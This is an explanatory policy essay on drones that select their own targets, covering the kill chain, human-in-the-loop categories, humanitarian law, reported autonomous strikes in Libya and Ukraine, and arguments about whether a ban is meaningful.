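# Can policy rule out a drone that selects its own targets?

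## What does it mean for a drone to select its own targets?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human action after a person activates it. Selecting a target means picking out a particular object or person to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and campaigners often call them "killer robots". The weapon can be a ship's gun, a missile or a drone, which is an aircraft with no crew aboard.

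Much of a drone's autonomy involves neither step. A drone may take off, hold its height and fly home by itself while its operator still chooses every target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, makes the same distinction. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper in support of a new treaty, does not define a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates alone or locks on to a target that somebody has already defined. Governments word their definitions differently, which can greatly affect what a ban would cover, but the American definition also depends on who selects the target.

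### One attack, step by step

The US Air Force divides an attack on a target such as an armoured vehicle behind a line of trees into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts his prediction that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains what its people do at each step. In plainer words, to fix a target is to identify and locate it, and selection happens in the step called "target".

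Finding means noticing something that might be a target. An analyst may spot the vehicle on a video feed, or software may scan the feed and flag anything with the outline of a vehicle.

Identifying the object is harder. Air Force staff try to determine whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what it is about to do. Image-recognition software is best suited to determining the type, but even there it makes mistakes that a person would rarely make. *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes a glint on a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check its automatic locks.

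Tracking keeps the vehicle in view during the other work. If the sensors lose it, the crew must identify it again and perhaps find it again. Either a person or a program can track it.

Somebody then has to select the vehicle as a target. In Air Force practice, staff check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval to attack. This can take longer than any other step. Software can do much of the preparation, such as ranking candidates by priority. The final step is the decision to attack this particular vehicle.

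The next step is engagement. The weapon's operator receives the order, and a person or a guidance program steers the weapon to the vehicle. A person or a program then examines the result and judges whether the vehicle needs a second strike.

In combat, the steps overlap. When the aircraft that detects a target also carries the weapon, finding and identifying the target may happen almost simultaneously, and the strike may go ahead without a long approval process. A fleeting target may leave only minutes for the whole sequence, so a person may have to choose quickly even when no machine is involved in the choice.

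### Four drones

An observer can learn little from a drone's airframe about who chooses its targets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Ukrainian crews can turn one type of small drone into a striker, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts. Ukrainian firms are also developing recognition and homing software that fits many models. Four drones that look alike on the ground could therefore attack the vehicle behind the trees in four different ways.

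The pilot of a *hand-flown drone* steers it all the way to impact by watching its camera feed. The pilot finds the vehicle, recognises it, keeps it in frame, chooses it and hits it. This control doesn't make the pilot's choice lawful. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Russian pilots who see their targets in real time and hit plainly civilian ones so often that people speak of a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

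The *lock-on drone* is designed to cope with jamming, which can cut the pilot's link before the drone arrives. Its terminal guidance software steers it over the final 100 to 1,000 metres, but needs a target from the pilot first. The Kyiv Independent explains that the pilot clicks on the vehicle while the video still works, and the drone keeps homing on it after the link fails. Armies want this because it makes attacks more likely to succeed. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* cites figures from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that put the success rate of attacks at 10–20% without autonomous navigation and around 70–80% with it. The software does the late tracking and steering, but the pilot selected the target by clicking on it. If the software drifts from the vehicle to a similar-looking shed, the drone has missed its target, as a badly aimed shell would, rather than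 selected a new one.

The *proposing drone* searches for targets itself. Its software compares the camera picture with stored descriptions, marks likely vehicles on the operator's screen and waits for the operator to approve one. The operator still selects the target, but only from the objects that the software has marked, which may leave out a real vehicle or include a puddle.

The operator of a *search-and-strike drone* specifies an area and a class of target, such as "armoured vehicles", and launches the drone. It then attacks whatever matches its target profile, the stored description that the software compares with its sensor readings. A profile can be a shape, a heat pattern, a speed and direction of travel, or a radar signal, and the matching need not involve AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Israel's Harpy,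 a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s.

The Harpy is also a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The term applies whether a person or the drone picks the target. Human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the final dive.

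| Step | Hand-flown drone | Lock-on drone | Proposing drone | Search-and-strike drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software, with a person checking | Software |
| Track | Person | Person, then software after the click | Software | Software |
| Select | Person | Person, by clicking | Person, by approving | Software |
| Engage | Person | Software | Software, after approval | Software |
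| Assess | Either | Either | Either | Either |

Before the strike, the pilot of a hand-flown or lock-on drone can point to the specific target, as can an operator who approves a target the drone proposes, but the operator of a search-and-strike drone can only describe it. According to the ICRC, users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

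American policy draws a similar distinction. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not, because naming the model does not determine which tanks the weapon will hit.

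Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote that directive, would object to any suggestion that humans are no longer involved. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he imagines a missile that flies beyond radio contact, switches on its seeker and finds a target by computer vision. A commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile, so accountable people exercised judgement, just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, which differ only in having a less capable seeker. Horowitz seems right that people remain responsible for the launch, but it doesn't follow that anyone chose the target. Before firing the current American air-to-air missile, the AMRAAM, a pilot picks up an aircraft on radar and determines that it is hostile, according to *Principles into Practice*, a work on AI and military ethics. When Horowitz's imagined missile is launched, nobody has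 yet picked out the aircraft it will hit. Similarly, a soldier who lays a landmine, which the ICRC counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, is responsible for it but doesn't know who will step on it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often classify these weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, set out definitions that legal writers still cite, including DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop* (2026). With a human *in* the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress,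 matches these to the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

The hand-flown, lock-on and proposing drones all have a human in the loop. With a search-and-strike drone, the human is on the loop if they can watch it and call off an attack, and out of the loop if they can't. The drone selects its own targets either way. If the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a dead radio link, a proposing drone holds its fire because it needs approval, while a supervised search-and-strike drone attacks.

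Some weapons, including some drones, can be switched from one arrangement to another. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect its ships, normally works under direct human control, but the operator turns on an automatic mode when more missiles come in than a person can follow. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack alone, according to Just Security. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Whether an Altius is a proposing drone depends on how its users run it.

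Horowitz would stop using the language of loops altogether, because it implies continuous supervision that even ordinary missiles do not have. Whether a human is in the loop for an AMRAAM, for example, depends on whether the loop includes the pilot's decision to launch or only the missile's flight to the target. Asking who selected the target avoids most of this trouble.

A drone that proposes targets for an operator to approve does not avoid the whole problem, since approval can be hollow. Human Rights Watch classed a supervised weapon as fully autonomous where the supervision was too limited to count. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer broadly in favour of autonomous weapons, who wrote that an override means little if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". An operator who accepts every marked vehicle within a second has formally selected each one without examining any. Pressure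 on this approval step is growing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that people may be unable to check such targeting fast enough.

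### The law that every attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to an attack whether a person or a machine selects the target. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front can illustrate all three.

Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may never direct an attack at civilians or their property. The truck is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers and becomes a civilian object again when that use ends. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the truck has stopped in a crowded market, a strike on it may well fail that test. *Precaution*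 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, so they must call off the strike if they see the soldiers climb out and a family climb in.

The ICRC insists that these duties fall on people and cannot be handed to a machine. The person who activates a search-and-strike drone must therefore judge in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is difficult with a truck, which can become or cease to be a lawful target during that time while looking the same. Tanks and warships are easier to judge in advance because they are military by nature and seldom change status. Most current use of autonomous weapons is against such objects, generally away from civilians.

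### Built, forbidden, prevented

Public argument about search-and-strike drones tends to mix up whether anyone can build them, whether states should forbid them, and whether forbidding them would stop anyone from using them. The first is an engineering question, and reports of use in Libya and Ukraine have some bearing on it. The second is a question of law and ethics, and a government might reasonably forbid a weapon that works very well. On the third, a ban does not necessarily prevent use. Anti-personnel mines are still in use nearly three decades after most states agreed to ban them. Drones add another difficulty, because if a drone that proposes targets for human approval can already carry out the whole attack, its owner may need to change little more than a setting to let it strike without approval.

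## Can such a drone be built, and has one been used?

Israeli engineers built the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that selects its own targets, more than thirty years ago. Its task was fairly easy because a working radar reveals its position by transmitting, and few civilian objects transmit similar signals. Trucks and soldiers give off no such signal, so a drone has to recognise them by their appearance. Small, cheap drones gained that ability only recently. Reports of drones selecting their own targets in combat come from Libya and, above all, Ukraine, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

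### How a drone matches a picture to a target profile

The research institute CSIS divides on-board recognition into three steps. The software first scans the camera image for anything of possible interest. It then classifies what it finds, for example as a vehicle, person or building. Finally, it tracks the object from frame to frame and estimates where it is heading.

Developers train the classification software on pictures in which people have already labelled the tanks, trucks and soldiers, adjusting it until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. The finished software measures how closely a patch of the picture resembles the tanks in its training pictures. It has no written definition of a tank to check against, so it can occasionally mistake a glint on a puddle for a vehicle. In flight, the software gives each object a label and a score for the strength of the match. An object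 fits the target profile if its label is on the list of permitted targets and its score is above a cut-off.

Lowering the cut-off makes the drone miss fewer tanks but attack more things that are not tanks. Because most things on the ground are not tanks, even a small error rate can produce more false targets than real ones. Suppose that a drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks, and that its software recognises nine tanks in ten and mistakes only 2% of everything else for a tank. It will mark 9 tanks and about 20 other things, so about two-thirds of the objects it marks will not be tanks. An operator who has to approve each target can reject those 20. A search-and-strike drone has no such operator, so its users rely on sending it somewhere that contains little besides tanks.

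Terminal guidance can use much simpler software. CSIS's April 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the homing system on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone. Once the operator has marked a target, the software follows an object that stands out from its background by contrast and movement. It does not classify the object, so it would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. An army with thousands of lock-on drones therefore doesn't necessarily have thousands that can find their own targets.

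### Why jamming pushes armies towards it

The pilot of an ordinary drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer blocks them with radio noise. CSIS describes two kinds of jammer that Russian forces use. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position by blocking signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the drone in the last seconds of its approach. Larger jammers with powerful generators disrupt signals across much wider areas.

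Terminal guidance works well against portable jammers because the pilot can click on the vehicle while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. It helps less against wide-area jamming, because if the video cuts out before the vehicle comes into view, the pilot can't select it. Hills and buildings cause the same problem by blocking the signal to a low-flying drone, as do jammers on the pilot's own side. When he commanded Ukraine's drone forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi complained that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

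An army can get round jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. But the cable is heavy and reduces the drone's range and payload, and every drone still needs its own pilot. The army could also send the drone to fixed coordinates, which works against a building but not against a truck that has since driven away. To hit the truck when the link is unlikely to survive that far, the army has to let the drone find a target on arrival. Terminal guidance and self-selection are both ways to deal with a lost link, and heavier jamming cuts the link earlier in the attack.

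Armies are also short of pilots. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat because Russia has many more people to send. Flying a small attack drone by hand takes a lot of skill, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit. With autonomous features, a new operator may need only half an hour to a day of training. Russia and Ukraine have put growing effort into drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

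### Libya

The first widely reported use was in the Libyan civil war. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts released a 548-page report on the conflict, with a short passage on Turkish-made drones, including a small quadcopter called the Kargu-2. According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), the passage went unnoticed until the magazine New Scientist reported on it some weeks later.

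The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Attacking without a data link does not by itself show that a drone selects its own targets, because a lock-on drone can also do this once its pilot has clicked on a target. The word "find" suggests that the drones could search for targets themselves. But the passage describes how the weapons were set up, and a drone with this capability may still have attacked under an operator's control. As Newshub pointed out, it is also unclear whether these drones killed anyone. The panel's report is reasonable evidence that a drone able to select targets was present in a war, but much weaker evidence that it selected a target itself.

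### Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine about two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes a claimed test of drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

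*Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to a defined part of the front three to five kilometres away, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. On arrival, the drones switched to a mode in which they searched for and attacked targets. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened, and Kokhanovskyy said that the targets hit included a few soldiers and one truck. He said that this was a test and that the Ukrainians never extended it to wider use.

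Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that machines have killed people at their sole discretion. The claim depends entirely on one man, who was not there, and nobody watched the attacks as they happened. A piloted drone that arrives afterwards can film bodies and a burnt truck, but on a busy front it may be hard to establish which weapon hit them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since it officially maintains that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

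The story is still technically plausible. The drones Kokhanovskyy described only had to reach an area and attack whatever their software could detect there, and he did not suggest that they tried to tell one kind of person from another. He also claimed modest results, which makes his account slightly more credible. Ten drones that hit a few soldiers and a truck may well have missed, or found nothing, more often than they succeeded.

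### The V2U

Russia's V2U is a catapult-launched loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured examples. In June, Ukrainian defence intelligence published its findings, describing the drone's main feature as an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025).

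The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, then dived at a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a nearby market. CSIS adds that the drones had left a preplanned route after detecting the vehicles and civilians, and treats the incident as a case of target selection by a group of drones. It also suggests, as an inference, that they kept formation by recognising coloured markings on one another's wings.

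An observer on the ground cannot tell from a drone's dive whether software or a pilot selected the target. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones identified them on their own. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often travel in them. A pilot may also have been involved. Ukrainian intelligence found that operators could fly the V2U by hand over a mobile-phone network, using live video from its camera, and the drones that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 still had the modems for this.

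CSIS reports that V2Us from October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. Without a link, they had no signal to jam, and no pilot could take over. These later drones are therefore much better evidence of attacks without an operator than the drones over the market. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone. "Likely" seems about right, because the case relies on recovered hardware and on observers' interpretation of how the drones behaved.

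CSIS doubts some claims of this kind. The maker of the Lancet, another Russian loitering munition, reported that the weapon had struck fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, apparently with the help of AI in the last phase. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how autonomous their drones are, and video alone is rarely enough to verify it.

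### Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented single attack is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on the work of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes its findings.

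The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Each contained a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia, the American chip maker, confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product. The Russians had not encrypted the data on board, so the experts could see the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. They could also read its code, which they said showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

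The lack of antennas and the radio silence make it very unlikely that a pilot was steering at the end. But a missile can also follow stored images of terrain to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, so this doesn't show that the drone selected its target. The evidence for selection is mainly the code, and readers have only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers inside two other wrecked drones, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in the story. Still, its experts had recovered similar drones before the attack, and the evidence fits together well.

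The description "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) needs some qualification, because operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The software was to pick the final target there and had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached a tank, because it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded. A person had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and software may have chosen a tank, but neither had selected the three people who died. They died because the drone made an error in flight and had no pilot to steer it around the building or call off the attack, not because software mistook a person for a target.

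The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. In April, CSIS had already written of civilian casualties from the V2U, but this doesn't contradict her, since "casualties" can mean wounded people.

### What such a drone can tell apart

A search-and-strike drone can clearly be built to hit targets of the right class, which is the least demanding task an army might give it. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as "very achievable", because they look so different from anything else the drone is likely to detect. The Harpy did the equivalent for radars decades ago.

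The success rates usually cited measure how often drones hit a target, not whether they can select one. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap, hand-flown drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage only 30 to 50%. Autonomous navigation over the last stretch raises this to around 70 to 80%. Crews can then often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which is roughly what those percentages imply. A skilled pilot's success rate only about doubles, so part of the benefit is that the software makes up for inexperience. CSIS published these figures in March 2025. They come from interviews, not controlled tests, and Ukrainian forces accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point.

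An operator had also already chosen the target in these attacks, so the 70 to 80% indicates how well the software steers towards a vehicle that a person has identified. A drone that selects its own targets could steer accurately towards the wrong object. Judging a search-and-strike drone would therefore also require knowing how many of the objects it selects are what its users wanted, and how many real targets it passes over.

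CSIS reports that object-recognition software does well in controlled conditions but less well in war, where both sides use inflatable tanks, false artillery and advanced camouflage. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images the software receives, and dense towns make recognition harder for both the software and trained operators. Calibre Defence adds that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has extensively changed the terrain.

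CSIS also credits AI with recognising decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Software trained on last month's decoys may well do better than a tired operator, until the enemy changes the decoys. Ukrainian developers therefore keep retraining their software on new pictures from the front, and prefer small models that they can update quickly. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions. Combat conditions thus roughly halve the range, but these figures don't measure how often the software makes mistakes.

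Such mistakes may not discourage an army much. The first version of the Molniya reportedly cost around $300, and the computer adds several hundred dollars, while a Lancet costs about $50,000. An army therefore loses little if a Molniya hits an inflatable tank. If the area contains no civilians, its commanders might reasonably decide that a drone that is often wrong is still worth launching.

The hardest task is to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering. CSIS describes a Ukrainian system that can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. These labels describe appearance, and a lawful target can look the same as an unlawful one. Calibre Defence cites the civilian vehicles that both armies use to get to and from the front. It would be very difficult for a drone to target these correctly unless its camera happened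 to catch uniformed soldiers getting in. CSIS writes that the V2U recognises vehicles and human activity from contrast, shape and motion, which could be much the same whether a van is carrying soldiers or parcels.

Surrender is at least as difficult. The law protects a soldier who has clearly given up, but the soldier has to communicate this to somebody. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have only a drone to surrender to. An operator watching the video can notice raised hands and break off the attack. Without a link to an operator, the drone would need software that reliably recognises the gesture, from above and at speed, and breaks off the attack in response.

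The combat reports describe incidents but give no error rates for telling civilians from soldiers. If no pilot was involved in the market attack, either the software failed to make that distinction or somebody had set it up not to. Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test implies that the unit avoided the problem by choosing the area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. That can be tolerable only if the people who launch the drones correctly judge that everyone in the area will be a lawful target when the drones arrive. Part of the moral argument over these weapons is whether software might one day make such distinctions better than a frightened soldier, but none of the cases so far shows it doing so.

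### How common it is now

Terminal guidance is widespread. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya comes with basic AI functions, according to CSIS. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Ukraine started on a smaller scale. In 2024 it began to buy 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

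Reports on drones that select their own targets describe tests and particular models. Meduza, relaying the New York Times, wrote in August 2026 that until then the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. No deaths from the Ukrainian tests had been reported by late August. In November, campaigners for a ban, who have little reason to play the problem down, said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in "some select instances" but not widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to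 more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The V2U makes that description a little uncertain. If Beskrestnov was right about 30 to 50 launches a day in May 2025, Russia was launching around a thousand a month. Operators could still fly it by hand then, and nobody outside the Russian forces knows how many of those drones chose their own targets. Beskrestnov thought the Russians were using the flights partly to train the software. There are therefore probably many more drones that can select a target than attacks in which one has been shown to do so.

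The same uncertainty applies to Ukraine. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) cites soldiers of the Khartiia brigade, who said in March that they use AI drones from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The software helps recognise a target, locks on to it and guides the drone in. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. That description does not make clear whether a person always picks the target first.

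McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. But given how fast both countries are building drones, she considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones will be operating on a battlefield within the next few years.

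## Does saying that a human should always choose settle whether a machine can?

Whether a drone can select its own targets depends on its sensors, its software and what is on the ground below it. People asked about this often reply that a human should always make the decision. They may be right, but their reply only states what they want armies and weapons makers to do. An engineer who has already built such a drone could say the same thing without contradiction.

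Saying that a human should always choose does answer a question about what ought to happen. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, describe a study in which researchers asked participants whether armed, fully autonomous versions of the Predator, a large American drone, should be developed. When people who had supported remote-controlled Predators for practical reasons, such as soldiers' safety, rejected the autonomous version, they did so on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. That principle would not have answered a question about whether engineers could build one.

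### Four inferences and their missing premises

Four arguments in this debate jump between what people can do, should do and will do. Some of the conclusions may be true, but each argument needs a further premise that people rarely state, and the real disagreement is usually about that premise.

Even if a drone that selects its own targets should not exist, someone may still build it unless everyone able to do so refrains or is stopped. Evidence from Ukraine suggests that this condition has already failed, since Russia has probably fielded such a drone. Few people would argue outright that the drone will not exist because it should not, but a government would be relying on that argument if it opposed such drones and therefore saw no need to prepare a defence against them.

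A ban on drones that select their own targets is not pointless merely because such drones can be built. That would follow only if a ban achieved nothing whenever people were able to break it. The law against murder is a counterexample. Countries need that law because almost any adult can kill someone. Murders still happen every day, but the law deters some people and allows the police to arrest others before they kill again. A ban on these drones might still turn out to be pointless, perhaps because nobody could detect violations or because the military advantage was too great to give up, but that needs a separate argument. States also have no police force above them, so the comparison doesn't show that a ban on drones would work as well as the law against murder.

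Anyone who argues that no rule is needed because drones that select their own targets don't work well yet must assume either that armies won't use a weapon that works badly, or that states will have time to agree on a rule once it works well. The first is doubtful, because a drone as cheap as the Molniya can be worth launching even if it often fails. The second depends on whether diplomats can work as quickly as engineers, and diplomats have been discussing these weapons at the UN for more than a decade.

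Supporters of a ban can make the same mistake in reverse. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article on American attitudes to autonomous weapons, separates objections that depend on the current state of the technology from objections that no improvement could remove. An example of the first kind is that software confuses civilians with fighters, and an example of the second is that death by algorithm is an affront to human dignity. Someone who wants a permanent ban only because today's drones make too many errors would lose that reason if drones made fewer errors than soldiers.

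The argument "Nobody can stop everyone, so nobody is bound" depends on an unstated premise that a rule binds people only if somebody can enforce it against all of them. Nobody accepts this about murder. The police leave many murders unsolved, but that doesn't give anyone else permission to kill.

A more serious version of this argument relies on reciprocity, the idea that a state should have to keep a rule only while its enemies keep it too. Some promises between states work like this. When states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, many reserved the right to reply in kind. But a state is released from such a promise by a particular enemy's violation, not by the general fact that nobody can stop everyone. States negotiating a treaty on drones could include or omit such a reservation.

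### What "ought implies can" does and does not excuse

Philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant. It holds that someone has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A person in Lima, for example, has no duty to pull a drowning swimmer out of the sea off Sydney. The principle does not work in the other direction, so an army's ability to do something doesn't mean that it should do it, or even that it is permitted to.

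To apply the principle, one has to say whose duty it is and what exactly the duty requires. Consider two possible duties of a single state:

- to refrain from using drones that select their own targets
- to ensure that nobody anywhere uses them

The state can fulfil its duty to refrain from using such drones. It can decline to buy them, set any it already owns to wait for an operator's approval, and punish any of its soldiers who change the setting. It therefore can't use "ought implies can" as an excuse. No state can ensure that nobody anywhere uses these drones, so no state has a duty to ensure it, but that doesn't remove the state's duty to refrain from using them itself. The state may also have more modest duties concerning others' use that it can fulfil, such as refusing to export the drones.

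Universal restraint isn't strictly impossible either, since each state can refrain and so all of them could refrain at the same time. That is unlikely, and no single government can guarantee it, but the principle that "ought implies can" requires only that states be able to refrain.

A government that is losing a war might reply that it *can't* refrain while the enemy's drones are killing its soldiers. It would usually mean that refraining would do too much harm. This could be a very good argument against accepting the duty, or for a right to respond with the same weapons, but the government would still be able to keep its drones on the ground.

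### Feasible or not, forbidden or not

Whether a weapon works and whether a treaty forbids it are separate facts, and there are real examples of all four combinations.

| | A treaty forbids it | No treaty specifically forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **It works** | Anti-personnel landmine | Harpy |
| **Its developers never got it to work** | Project Excalibur's X-ray laser, if placed in orbit | The Panjandrum |

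The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, works, and no treaty specifically bans it, although each use must comply with international humanitarian law. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the people who launch a Harpy can no longer override it once it finds a target that meets its programmed parameters. Critics of autonomous weapons object that no person chooses the particular target. That is also true of anti-personnel mines, but most states have joined a treaty that forbids members to use them.

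Project Excalibur was an American attempt in the 1980s to destroy missiles with X-rays from a nuclear explosion. Underground tests never led to a usable weapon. Placing one in orbit would have broken the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids stationing nuclear weapons there. The Panjandrum was a huge rocket-driven wheel that British engineers built in the Second World War to carry explosives up a defended beach. No treaty mentions it, but it kept veering off course in trials, and the engineers gave it up.

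A search-and-strike drone has no single place in this grid, because whether it works depends on its task. Drones can already recognise armoured vehicles in open country, but nobody has shown one that reliably recognises a surrendering soldier. Better software could move a drone from the bottom row to the top, and a new treaty could move it from right to left, but neither change would cause the other. The grid also doesn't show whether anyone uses the weapon, and some armies still use anti-personnel mines.

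### How firm the preference is

Opinion polls measure the preference for human choice directly. Campaigners also give the polls some legal weight because of the Martens Clause in the treaties on the law of war. Where no treaty applies, the clause still protects people on the basis of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about how to apply it.

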